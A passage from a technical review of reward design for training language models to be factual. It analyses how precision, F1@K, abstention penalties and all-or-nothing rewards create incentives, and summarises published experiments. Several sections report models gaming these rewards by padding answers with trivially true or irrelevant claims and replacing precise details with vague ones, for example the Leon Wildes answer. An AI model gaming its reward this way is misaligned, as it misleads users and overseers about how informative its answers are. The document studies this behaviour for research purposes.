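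Chen and colleagues' reward is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. If S of T claims are supported, adding a claim with probability p of support changes the expected score from S/(T+1) to (S+p)/(T+2), which is an increase only if p is greater than the current score. The Varnholt biography scores 0.6. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time both about where she worked and about who she shared a laboratory with, and the search confirms 95% of true statements about employers but 50% of true statements about laboratory colleagues. The chances of support are then about 0.86 and 0.45, so naming the employer raises the expected score and naming the colleague lowers it, although the policy is equally likely to be right about both.

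Under GRPO, a biography of Varnholt is compared only with other biographies of Varnholt, and the ones that leave out the laboratory tend to score higher. One that makes the generic claim that she "worked with other scientists" scores higher still. The incentive for the policy to leave out what it knows is therefore strongest on subjects where a reader would have most trouble finding the information elsewhere.

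A reward that counts only contradicted claims as errors does not penalise undocumented facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proposes such a reward, Binary RAR. Another method, KLCF, removes unresolved claims from its training data. But any rule that exempts all unresolved claims also exempts the vague ones.

### Training verifiers on the third label

A reward that treats unresolved claims separately needs a verifier that can recognise them. This is difficult for the small models that are practical to run on thousands of training answers. Niwa and colleagues gave four open models the passage that settled each claim, and then added the user's question and the full answer. With the extra context, one model's share of "supported" labels rose from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The other three open models also shifted strongly towards "supported", while two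 commercial models changed much less. The fast checker VeriFastScore may have the same bias because it reads the whole answer and the evidence in one pass, though unlike these models it was trained for the task.

Two projects have used reinforcement learning to train verifiers that label claims as supported, refuted or "not enough information", the usual label for unresolved claims. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters that search a fixed collection up to three times before giving a verdict. A correct label earns up to two points, with further points for citing the right evidence and following the output format. For a supported or refuted claim, the model gets the full two points only if it also cites all the evidence that the annotators listed, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full points. "Not enough information" has no such condition, since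 there may be nothing to cite, so it is the safer guess when a search has failed.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the open web, with up to 30 searches and page visits per claim. They added a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Only 556 of the 7,483 claims in the reinforcement-learning data had the label "not enough information". Without a correction, the training signal from these claims shrank to almost nothing, so Wang and colleagues gave them 1.5 times the normal weight.

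The table gives the percentage of "not enough information" claims that each verifier labelled correctly before and after reinforcement learning. For Wang and colleagues, "before" means after training on worked examples but before reinforcement learning.

| Verifier | Test claims | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Qwen model) | FEVEROUS, varied claims about Wikipedia content | 40.5% | 45.2% |
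| | EX-FEVER, claims that need several facts | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| | FEVER, short claims about Wikipedia content | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| | SciFact, scientific claims | 63.7% | 90.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | AVeriTeC, real-world claims | 12.7% | 11.4% |
| | ClaimPlus, recent claims from fact-checking sites | 24.3% | 53.9% |
| | Climate-FEVER, climate claims | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| | HealthFC, health claims | 26.1% | 39.8% |

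The two sets of results are not directly comparable. In a fixed collection, "not enough information" means that the collection doesn't contain the answer, but on the open web somebody may have published it. Wang et al. therefore left SciFact's unresolved claims out of their tests. He et al. also discarded about 30% of their data, keeping only claims for which GPT-4o chose exactly the right label and evidence. This presumably removed many of the ambiguous claims that a reward has to handle.

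When the web verifier answered "not enough information" on HealthFC, it was right 83% of the time. But the published rates imply that it gave a definite verdict to about 250 of HealthFC's 423 unresolved claims, split roughly equally between supported and refuted. Part of this may reflect different standards of evidence, since HealthFC's labels rest on systematic reviews and clinical trials, while a web search also finds pages that confidently recommend a remedy. If a reward added points for supported claims and subtracted them for contradicted ones, such a verifier would raise or lower the score for unresolved claims almost at random.

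A larger verifier doesn't necessarily handle unresolved claims better. Without extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled fewer of them correctly than the 3-billion-parameter one on all four of He and colleagues' tests, often marking them as refuted. The larger Llama model, however, did slightly better than the smaller one. The verifier's confidence is not a reliable guide either, because higher confidence went with higher accuracy for supported and refuted verdicts but with lower accuracy for "not enough information".

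### Weighting verdicts by their reliability

If confidence can't identify the bad verdicts, a reward needs another test of reliability. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2026) checks whether a verdict depends on the evidence. The verifier scores a claim from −1 (contradicted) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (supported), then scores it again without the evidence sentence most similar to the claim. A large change suggests that the verdict depended on that sentence, while a small one suggests that the verifier relied on something else, such as how plausible the claim sounds. In a pilot with 100 questions, the verdicts whose scores changed most were the most accurate for all three verifiers tested.

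The size of the change, Δ, sets a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

Here 0.16 is the median change in a calibration sample. Suppose the evidence gives Varnholt's date of birth, and the verifier scores the claim at 0.9. Removing the sentence that gives the date lowers the score to 0, so Δ is 0.9, the weight is 0.98 and the claim receives 0.88. Now suppose the evidence doesn't mention the laboratory, but the verifier wrongly scores the claim at −0.8, as if the evidence contradicted it. Removing a sentence doesn't change the score, so Δ is 0, the weight is 0.31 and the penalty shrinks to −0.25.

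The weight also affects which words training reinforces. If the answer as a whole has an advantage of +1, a fully trusted verdict would give the words about the laboratory an advantage of −0.8 and make them less probable. With a weight of 0.31, their advantage is +0.44, so they become more probable along with the rest of the answer. This would protect a true but undocumented detail, but it would protect a vague sentence equally well, because removing evidence doesn't change its score either.

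The same formula can reduce the reward for generic claims. If several sentences show that Varnholt was a scientist, removing one hardly changes the score, so a claim that would have earned 0.9 earns 0.28. This discourages padding, but it also reduces the reward for a precise date that appears in two places.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on two models with 3 billion parameters, training them on questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. The smaller Qwen model's average score on four hallucination tests was 25.4 with weighting and 24.4 when every verdict was treated as fully reliable. Because the training questions came with evidence and all four tests use short answers, the experiment provides little evidence about long answers on subjects for which the search finds nothing.

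## What dropping, neutral credit and penalties each reward

Even if a verifier labelled every claim correctly, the designer of a reward would still have to decide how to score unresolved claims. The designer can leave them out of the count, or give them full credit, half credit, no credit or a penalty. The choice changes what the policy gains by writing vaguely, and simple algebra shows by how much. The algebra assumes that the policy knows how likely each of its claims is to be supported and that the verifier's mistakes are random, though neither is quite true in practice.

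### Rewards that take an average

Factual precision is the mean of the points for each claim, 1 if it is supported and 0 if not. Suppose an answer has T claims with a mean credit of m. Adding a claim with an expected credit of e changes the expected mean from m to (mT + e)/(T + 1), which is a change of

(e − m)/(T + 1)

An extra claim therefore raises the score only if e is greater than m. The same condition holds for Chen and colleagues' reward, which is an average that also counts one claim that always fails.

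Take an answer with 8 supported claims and 2 contradicted ones, which scores 0.800. The policy could stop there or add one more sentence. A precise claim, such as a date of birth, might have a 60% chance of support and a 40% chance of contradiction. Adding it lowers the expected score to 8.6/11, or 0.782. A generic claim with a 98% chance of support raises it to 8.98/11, or 0.816. If the policy instead adds a vague sentence that the verifier is certain to leave unresolved, the result depends on the rule:

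| Rule for unresolved claims | Score with the vague sentence | The policy's options, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the count | 0.800 | Generic claim, then vague sentence or nothing (equal), then precise claim |
| Half credit | 0.773 | Generic claim, nothing, precise claim, vague sentence |
| No credit | 0.727 | Generic claim, nothing, precise claim, vague sentence |
| Full credit | 0.818 | Vague sentence, generic claim, nothing, precise claim |

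Adding the precise claim scores lower than adding nothing under all four rules, because its 60% is below the answer's mean of 80%. Half credit and no credit both rank the vague sentence last, where most readers would want it. But the generic claim scores higher than the precise one under every rule, because the verifier can resolve it and the rule for unresolved claims never applies.

Even for a more knowledgeable policy, whose date has a 90% chance of being supported, stating the date raises the expected score only to 0.809, which is better than stopping but worse than the generic claim. When every claim has equal weight and the verifier makes no mistakes, a less specific version of a fact, such as the decade instead of the date, earns at least as much expected credit as the more specific one.

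The 60% example assumed that the evidence contradicts the date whenever it doesn't support it. In the samples from Song, Niwa, Saeed and their colleagues, most claims without support were unresolved instead. So suppose the date has a 60% chance of support, a 35% chance of staying unresolved and a 5% chance of contradiction. If unresolved claims get no credit, the expected score is still 0.782. If the rule drops them, it is

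0.60 × 0.818 + 0.35 × 0.800 + 0.05 × 0.727 = 0.807

and stating the date now pays. Under dropping, what matters is how often the evidence supports the claim when it settles it at all, which here is 60 times out of 65, or 92%. That is a real advantage for true but poorly documented details. The cost is that the policy can also add as many vague sentences as it likes without lowering its score.

Dropping also requires a rule for scoring answers that have no countable claims left. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced a method called FAITH, the resulting model answered in a few words, and most of its answers to general instructions contained no claims. Its precision on those instructions was 0.101 if answers without claims scored zero and 0.781 if they were skipped. A team using the score as a reward would have to choose the rule before training, because a policy that scores well without making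 claims has no incentive to make any.

Half credit for unresolved claims pulls an average score towards 0.5, so it rewards padding in answers that score below 0.5 and penalises it in answers that score above. A weaker answer with 4 supported claims and 6 contradicted ones scores 0.400. Adding one unresolved claim raises its score to 4.5/11, or 0.409, and adding ten raises it to 9/20, or 0.450. The same ten claims would lower the stronger answer's score from 0.800 to 0.650. Averaging +1 for supported claims, 0 for unresolved ones and −1 for contradicted ones is the same rule on a different scale.

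Under half credit, adding vague sentences raises an answer's score only if that score is below 0.5, which happens only when the answer has more contradicted claims than supported ones. In the samples above, supported claims outnumbered contradicted ones by nearly four to one or more, so half credit would normally discourage vague sentences. It would reward them only in answers the policy gets mostly wrong, where they would partly hide the failure.

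### Rewards that take a sum

Other rewards add up points instead of averaging them. Suppose a supported claim earns 1 point, a contradicted claim loses λ points and an unresolved claim gets c points, where c may be positive, zero or negative. A precise claim with a probability p of being right, and otherwise contradicted, has an expected credit of p − λ(1 − p), or (1 + λ)p − λ. It beats a vague sentence worth c when

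p > (c + λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 and c = 0, the policy should be precise if it has a better than 50% chance of being right. The threshold is 75% at c = 0.5 and 25% at c = −0.5.

When the reward is a sum, a vague sentence adds c regardless of what else is in the answer. If c is 0, the total doesn't change, so "neutral" is accurate here. If c is positive, the policy can increase its reward without limit by adding vague sentences. At c = 0.5, ten of them earn as much as five correct facts.

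A negative c lowers the threshold for precise claims only when the policy has to reply with something, as in short question answering. If the policy can leave things out, it will skip the vague sentence and score 0, so a precise claim raises the reward only if its expected score is above 0. The threshold then stays at λ/(1 + λ), or 50% for λ = 1. In a biography, for example, a penalty on vague sentences removes them without making the policy more likely to state uncertain dates.

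The formula still holds when a precise claim can also be unresolved, provided that p is the chance of support among the cases that the evidence settles. Suppose, as before, that the policy is right 90% of the time about who shared a laboratory with Edda Varnholt, and that a search confirms half of the true statements and contradicts half of the false ones. The claim then has a 45% chance of support, a 5% chance of contradiction and a 50% chance of staying unresolved. With λ = 1 and c = 0, naming the colleague earns 0.40 points on average. If the verifier has only one "unsupported" label and the reward subtracts a point for it, naming the colleague loses 0.10 points on average, even though the policy is just as likely to be right.

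A positive c has a worse side effect on obscure subjects. If nobody has written about a laboratory, a claim about an invented colleague there might have no chance of being supported and only a 2% chance of being contradicted. At c = 0.5, that claim earns 0.47 points on average. At c = 0, it loses 0.02 points on average, which is too small a penalty to deter much.

Neither λ nor c discourages generic claims. If the generic version has probability g of being right and the precise version has probability p, the policy gains (1 + λ)(g − p) by choosing the generic one. With g at 99% and p at 90%, the gain is 0.09 points when errors carry no penalty, 0.18 when the penalty is one point and 0.90 when it is nine. Raising the penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to write "the 1930s" instead of an exact year. A team that raises it in response to hallucinated dates should expect fewer wrong dates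 but also fewer correct exact ones.

### Thresholds for answering a question

Researchers have mostly studied this arithmetic on short questions, where c is the reward for saying "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% for every question, regardless of difficulty. *TIAR* varies the reward for abstaining with the share of attempts at a question that succeed, and sets it to 0 when half of them do. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but tunes the reward for abstaining.

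The thresholds in use vary a good deal:

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Stated confidence target of 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 20 | 1 | −20 | 0 | 95% |

In KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, declining earns 1 point. They note that an attempt has an expected reward of 3p − 1, where p is the probability of answering correctly, so attempting earns more on average only if p is above two-thirds. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, which deducts λ points for a wrong answer. At λ = 20, a small model trained on logic puzzles ended up declining all of them.

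The stated confidence target is a proposal by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They would add a sentence to each test question telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting λ = t/(1 − t) into λ/(1 + λ) gives back t, so the best policy is the one the instruction describes. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to two-thirds.)

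Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers, because ordinary accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right. Their 2026 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, makes the same case. Stating the penalty may not be enough to stop models guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

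Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that bluffs on a question about a date, writing "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Accuracy scoring encourages the bluff because the vaguer answer earns nothing. Factual precision encourages the vaguer answer because "born in autumn" is a supported claim that earns the same point as the exact day. Whether a model becomes too precise or too vague therefore depends on how the grader marks an answer that is correct but incomplete. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every response, and mention hedging and omitting details as other ways to signal uncertainty.

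### How well the threshold predicts behaviour

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of c by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with three different rewards for abstaining. In their table, truthfulness is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
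| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The changes go in the direction the formula predicts, and their sizes roughly match it too. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 turned a net 9.7% of the answers into abstentions, of which 6.1 points had been correct and 3.6 wrong. That is 63% correct, which fits answers whose chance of being right lay between the old threshold of 50% and the new one of 75%. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 turned 8.6% into abstentions, and only 13% of these had been correct, below the 25% to 50% the formula predicts. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they are only a rough test of the formula.

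Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward strikes the best balance, but their truthfulness score is the same as that reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong one. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with the neutral reward, about 52 against 49. The value of c represents how much an honest "I don't know" is worth to the user, and an experiment scored with one value of c can't show that this value is right.

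GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a 0 reward for abstaining depends on those answers. If two of four answers are wrong (−1 each) and two abstain, the mean reward is −0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more probable. If three are correct (+1 each) and one abstains, the mean is 0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of −0.75 and becomes less probable. The 0 reward therefore pushes the policy towards abstaining on questions it gets wrong and answering those it gets right, as Wei and colleagues intended.

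The standard version of GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the effect of the penalty's size. In the group with two wrong answers and two abstentions, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 1, the standard deviation is 4.5 and the advantages are still +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in any group with only two different rewards. The advantages can depend on λ only in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in the paper's training runs. When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, a single model learned to abstain more often as the target in its prompt rose.

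Wei and colleagues' version of GRPO includes the division, so by the same argument the differences between their three models can have come only from groups with all three outcomes. Scores for long answers take many values, so a group of biographies rarely has just two. When a group has more than two, the division rescales the differences within it but preserves their relative sizes, and the calculations for averages and sums still apply.

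### Rewards that fail the whole answer for one error

Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their framework to long answers by counting an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. Binary RAR, the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, works almost like this. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, looking only for contradictions, and gives it 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise.

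Suppose each precise claim independently has a 5% chance of being both wrong and caught. An answer with n such claims then passes with probability 0.95^n, which is 49% for 14 claims and 21% for 30. These figures depend on the evidence as well as the policy. The 5% could mean that 10% of the claims are wrong and the documents reveal half of the errors. Binary RAR gives its verifier the eight passages that best match the answer, so the verifier misses errors on points those passages don't cover.

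Under this reward, a correct claim can't raise the chance of passing, and an unresolved sentence never lowers it. A biography with 14 precise claims passes 49% of the time, and adding ten vague sentences doesn't change that. If the policy replaces the 14 precise claims with generic ones that each have a 1% chance of being caught, the biography passes 87% of the time. "I don't know" gets full marks because it contains nothing to contradict. In the sum formula, a wrong answer has no penalty and abstaining scores a full point, so the threshold for answering is 100%.

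The designers rely on a separate penalty in the training objective to prevent a collapse into vagueness. The penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. A policy that stopped giving dates would incur it, so the result depends on whether the gain from passing more often outweighs the penalty. The penalty's weight is therefore as important as the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also stops training if the model's performance on any general test falls by more than 10%.

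Averaging rewards encourages padding, and the all-or-nothing reward removes that incentive. Under factual precision, adding ten generic claims to an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported would raise its score from 0.800 to 0.890. Under Binary RAR, the extra claims add nothing to the reward and slightly increase the risk of losing it. However, replacing a precise claim with a vague one still raises the expected reward.

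Each additional doubtful claim also matters less as an answer gets longer. If every claim has a 5% risk of error, the first lowers the chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the fifteenth by 2.4 points and the thirty-first by 1.1 points. The reward therefore does little to discourage another doubtful date in an answer that will probably fail anyway. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails, which would happen on 38% of prompts with groups of four and 30 claims per answer. The reward has most influence on answers of moderate length, where some of the group pass and others fail.

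The result changes if the reward subtracts a point for a failed answer and gives 0 for declining, as TruthRL does for short questions. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the whole answer has more than a 50% chance of being free of errors. At a 5% risk of error per claim, a biography passes this threshold with up to 13 claims (51%) but not with 14 (49%). A biography with 12 claims, or 5, would do better than one with 13, because each claim removed raises the expected score.

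### F1@K and the reward for more facts

The usual score that combines precision with the amount of detail is F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted. K is a number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains it as the point up to which a user cares about getting more facts. For an answer with S supported claims out of T:

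- precision is P = S/T
- recall is R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that an answer needs to be both highly factual and sufficiently detailed to score well.

As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

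F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

If S of an answer's T claims are supported and S is less than K, its F1@K is 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score to 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1), which is higher if p is greater than S/(T + K), or half the current F1@K. Since F1@K can't exceed 1, adding a claim that is more likely than not to be supported always raises the expected score until the answer has K supported claims.

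With K = 20, the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has an F1@K of 16/30, or 0.533, and adding any claim with a better than 27% chance of support raises the expected score. Adding the date, which has a 60% chance, raises it to 0.555, whereas precision alone would fall. An unresolved sentence leaves the score unchanged if the rule drops it, and lowers it to 0.516 if the rule counts it without credit. F1@K therefore restores the incentive to state a doubtful fact, but it still rewards the generic claim more than the date. Both count equally towards K, and the generic claim's 98% chance of support raises the expected score to 0.579.

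The incentive to add uncertain claims drops sharply once an answer has K supported claims. If K is 20, an answer with 19 supported claims out of 24 gains on average from another claim whose chance of support is above about 43%. An answer with 20 out of 25 already has full recall, so another claim helps only if it raises precision, which takes a chance of support above about 80%. This is the same rule as for a reward that averages over claims.

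K therefore determines how long the policy has a reason to keep adding facts, and it has no natural value. Song and colleagues set K for each type of prompt to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. This makes sense for a ranking, but K then depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

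A high K can encourage guessing. FactAlign, another method in the same study, treats an answer as a good training example if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. The untrained model wrote about 46 claims per answer with 31 supported, far short of 100, so adding a claim with about a 21% chance of being supported would have improved the expected score. Training at such a setting can therefore reward the model for including dates that are probably wrong.

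The detail term in Chen and colleagues' reward is a weight multiplied by log(1 + S), where S is the number of supported claims. This avoids the sudden stop, because each further supported claim adds less than the one before. The ninth adds 0.105 times the weight, and the 51st adds 0.019 times. Amatya and colleagues report that the published code sets this weight to zero, which leaves only the weak preference for longer answers that comes from adding one to the denominator.

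### When the assumptions fail

These thresholds all apply to a policy that knows its chance of being right on each claim. He and colleagues call this idealised behaviour and don't treat it as a guarantee, since a trained model's uncertainty may not match its accuracy. The effect of a mismatch depends on how strict the reward is.

A strict penalty can make a policy vague about everything if it can't tell which claims it is likely to get right. Suppose the policy gives the right date of birth for 95% of famous people and 25% of obscure ones, and its prompts contain equal numbers of each. If it can tell the two groups apart, it should state dates only for the famous people at any threshold between 25% and 95%. If it can't, its best estimate is a 60% chance of being right about each person. With λ = 1 and a threshold of 50%, it then states every date and gets most of the obscure ones wrong. With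 λ = 3 and a threshold of 75%, it states none, including the dates of famous people, which it would nearly always have got right.

The assumption about the verifier fails when the verifier rejects many claims that deserve support. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all claims and, like VeriScore in Amatya and colleagues' check, is right in 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Of every 200 claims, it correctly accepts 97 and wrongly rejects 35, so it accepts only 73% of the claims that deserve support. A claim with a 90% chance of deserving support then has about a 67% chance of being accepted, which is too low to improve an answer that already scores 0.800.

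If the verifier made mistakes equally often on all kinds of claims, the differences between the policy's options would shrink but their order would stay the same. It probably makes more mistakes on precise claims, which need more specific evidence. If it fails to confirm 30% of true dates, a date that the policy always gets right has only a 70% chance of being counted as supported. Adding that date to the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 would lower its expected score from 0.800 to 0.791.

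## What models did when trained on these rewards

The thresholds in the previous section assume a policy that always finds the highest-reward option. A real policy starts with behaviour learned in earlier training, sees a few thousand prompts and is usually penalized for drifting from its starting model, so only experiments can show what it ends up writing. Three teams designed rewards of this kind and published detailed results, and two other teams reran some of the designs. In most of the original runs, the share of supported claims rose a lot. As a side effect, some models padded their answers with claims that were easy to get right, and others cut their answers short.

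### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues trained one model several times with different parts of the reward switched on, so their results are the easiest to interpret. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Another Meta model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 training questions that sound like ordinary chatbot prompts but need factual answers, such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" They used 3,000 of these to teach the model from worked examples and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

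For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the full reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The first term is precision with the extra 1 in the denominator, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a judge, the original Llama model, prefers the policy's answer to its own, and 0 otherwise. The judge is prompted to answer the question and then pick the better of the two answers without trying to verify any facts. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. At μ = 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

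The researchers tested the trained models on six sets of questions. They used the slower original VeriScore, which runs on different models from their training version. They also had GPT-4o compare each answer with the untrained model's answer, so 50% means that the two were equally good. These are the averages:

| Reward used in training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
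|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

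The model trained on precision alone made fewer than half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers only 43.5% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported claims further, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had inflated its precision and supported-claim count with general statements that were true but less relevant.

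This is expected when a reward averages over claims. A general truth is almost always more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim, so adding one raises the average. Neither the precision term nor the detail term depends on whether a claim answers the question.

In an extreme case from early experiments, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The claim that he was an immigration attorney is generic, a VeriScore-type extractor would probably skip the remark about missing details, and the facts about immigration law are easy to support. The answer scored well on precision and detail, although it gave only one fact about Wildes.

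The detail term had a surprisingly large effect for such a small term. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.0024 to the reward. The extra 1 in the denominator already favours longer answers about as strongly, since going from 40 to 49 claims at 70% precision adds 0.003. Training may amplify small differences that are always in the same direction, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance. The table has a single result for each setting, so the 6.6-point gap in preference between these two rows is weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

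Adding the relevance judge raised the preference rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. When the reward for detail was strong (λ = 0.1), the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but even with the judge, GPT-4o again preferred the original's answers more often.

Results also differed between easy and hard questions, which the averages don't show. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by humans, the main model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, the largest gain of the six. Supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model only 47.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. Reinforcement learning gave the model no documents to learn from, so most of the dozen additional supported claims must be facts that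 the original model knew but left out, or easier statements. The low preference rate suggests that many were easier statements.

### Habits learned before the reward

Some of the loss of detail comes from training done before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first trained the model on its own answers to a prompt with two worked examples, which show how to leave out or blur uncertain details. In the first, about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, the reasoning leaves open whether two or six strikers died the day before and ends with a plan to "just mention multiple casualties". It also leaves out the rally's starting time. The second, about a cave with prehistoric paintings, includes the advice to be "precise but not overly specific if unsure". However, the prompt also asks for as many specific details as possible.

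The researchers sampled ten answers in this style to each question and kept the one with the highest precision. A model trained on these answers had a precision of 55.9%, up from 45.0%, but made only 17.5 supported claims per answer, down from 23.5. The policy had therefore already been trained to replace numbers with vaguer phrases before reinforcement learning began, so a comparison with the original model can't show how much of the vagueness the reward caused. Some of these replacements are ones a careful writer would make.

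Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on stored answers ranked by precision. They paired only answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%, so that the model would not simply learn to write less. This version kept its detail, with 25.7 supported claims per answer, and reached a precision of 67.8%. But GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, about the same rate as for the model trained on precision and detail.

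Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning with a tenth of the training steps. Precision rose only slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual instructions. The number of supported claims fell on both, and the reward stayed flat. They treat this as a test of the smaller training budget, not a refutation. They also found claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of this model's biographies. The reward counts these claims like any others.

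The 36% is the most reliable figure available for padding with true statements, but training didn't necessarily cause it. The reward hardly changed during that run, so the model may have written such claims from the start. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method in the study that produced long answers, including methods with quite different rewards. Scoring claims separately therefore overstates how well all these models answer the question, even those not trained on that score.

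### Paying only for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained two of Alibaba's open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with its all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR. The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. To avoid slow web searches during training, the researchers saved up to ten pages for each prompt beforehand, using the WildChat answer as the search query. The saved pages therefore mostly cover what that answer said, so a model that strays from the subject is less likely to contradict them, whether or not its claims are true.

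For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with VeriScore's precision as the reward. The table gives the percentage of claims that evidence did not support, the percentage of wrong answers on PopQA (short factual questions), and scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges how well answers follow instructions.

| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, rare subjects | Wrong answers, PopQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
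|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| | VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| | Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 81.9% | 50.5% | 82.2% | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| | VeriScore | 61.1% | 32.6% | 73.0% | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| | Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 46.6% | 43.0 | 12.5 |

Both rewards made long answers much more accurate. VeriScore lowered the larger model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. The researchers report that the model exploited VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant information and by replacing informative details with high-level, trivially true statements. They give example answers but no count of how often this happened.

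The comparison is less clear-cut than the AlpacaEval result suggests. The smaller model lost only 3.3 points under VeriScore, so the damage depends on the model. The description of the VeriScore baseline also mentions no detail or relevance term, so the baseline is probably closest to the precision-only row in Chen and colleagues' table, which also did badly. The 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, despite the researchers' rule of stopping at a 10% drop, and an earlier checkpoint would probably have lost less.

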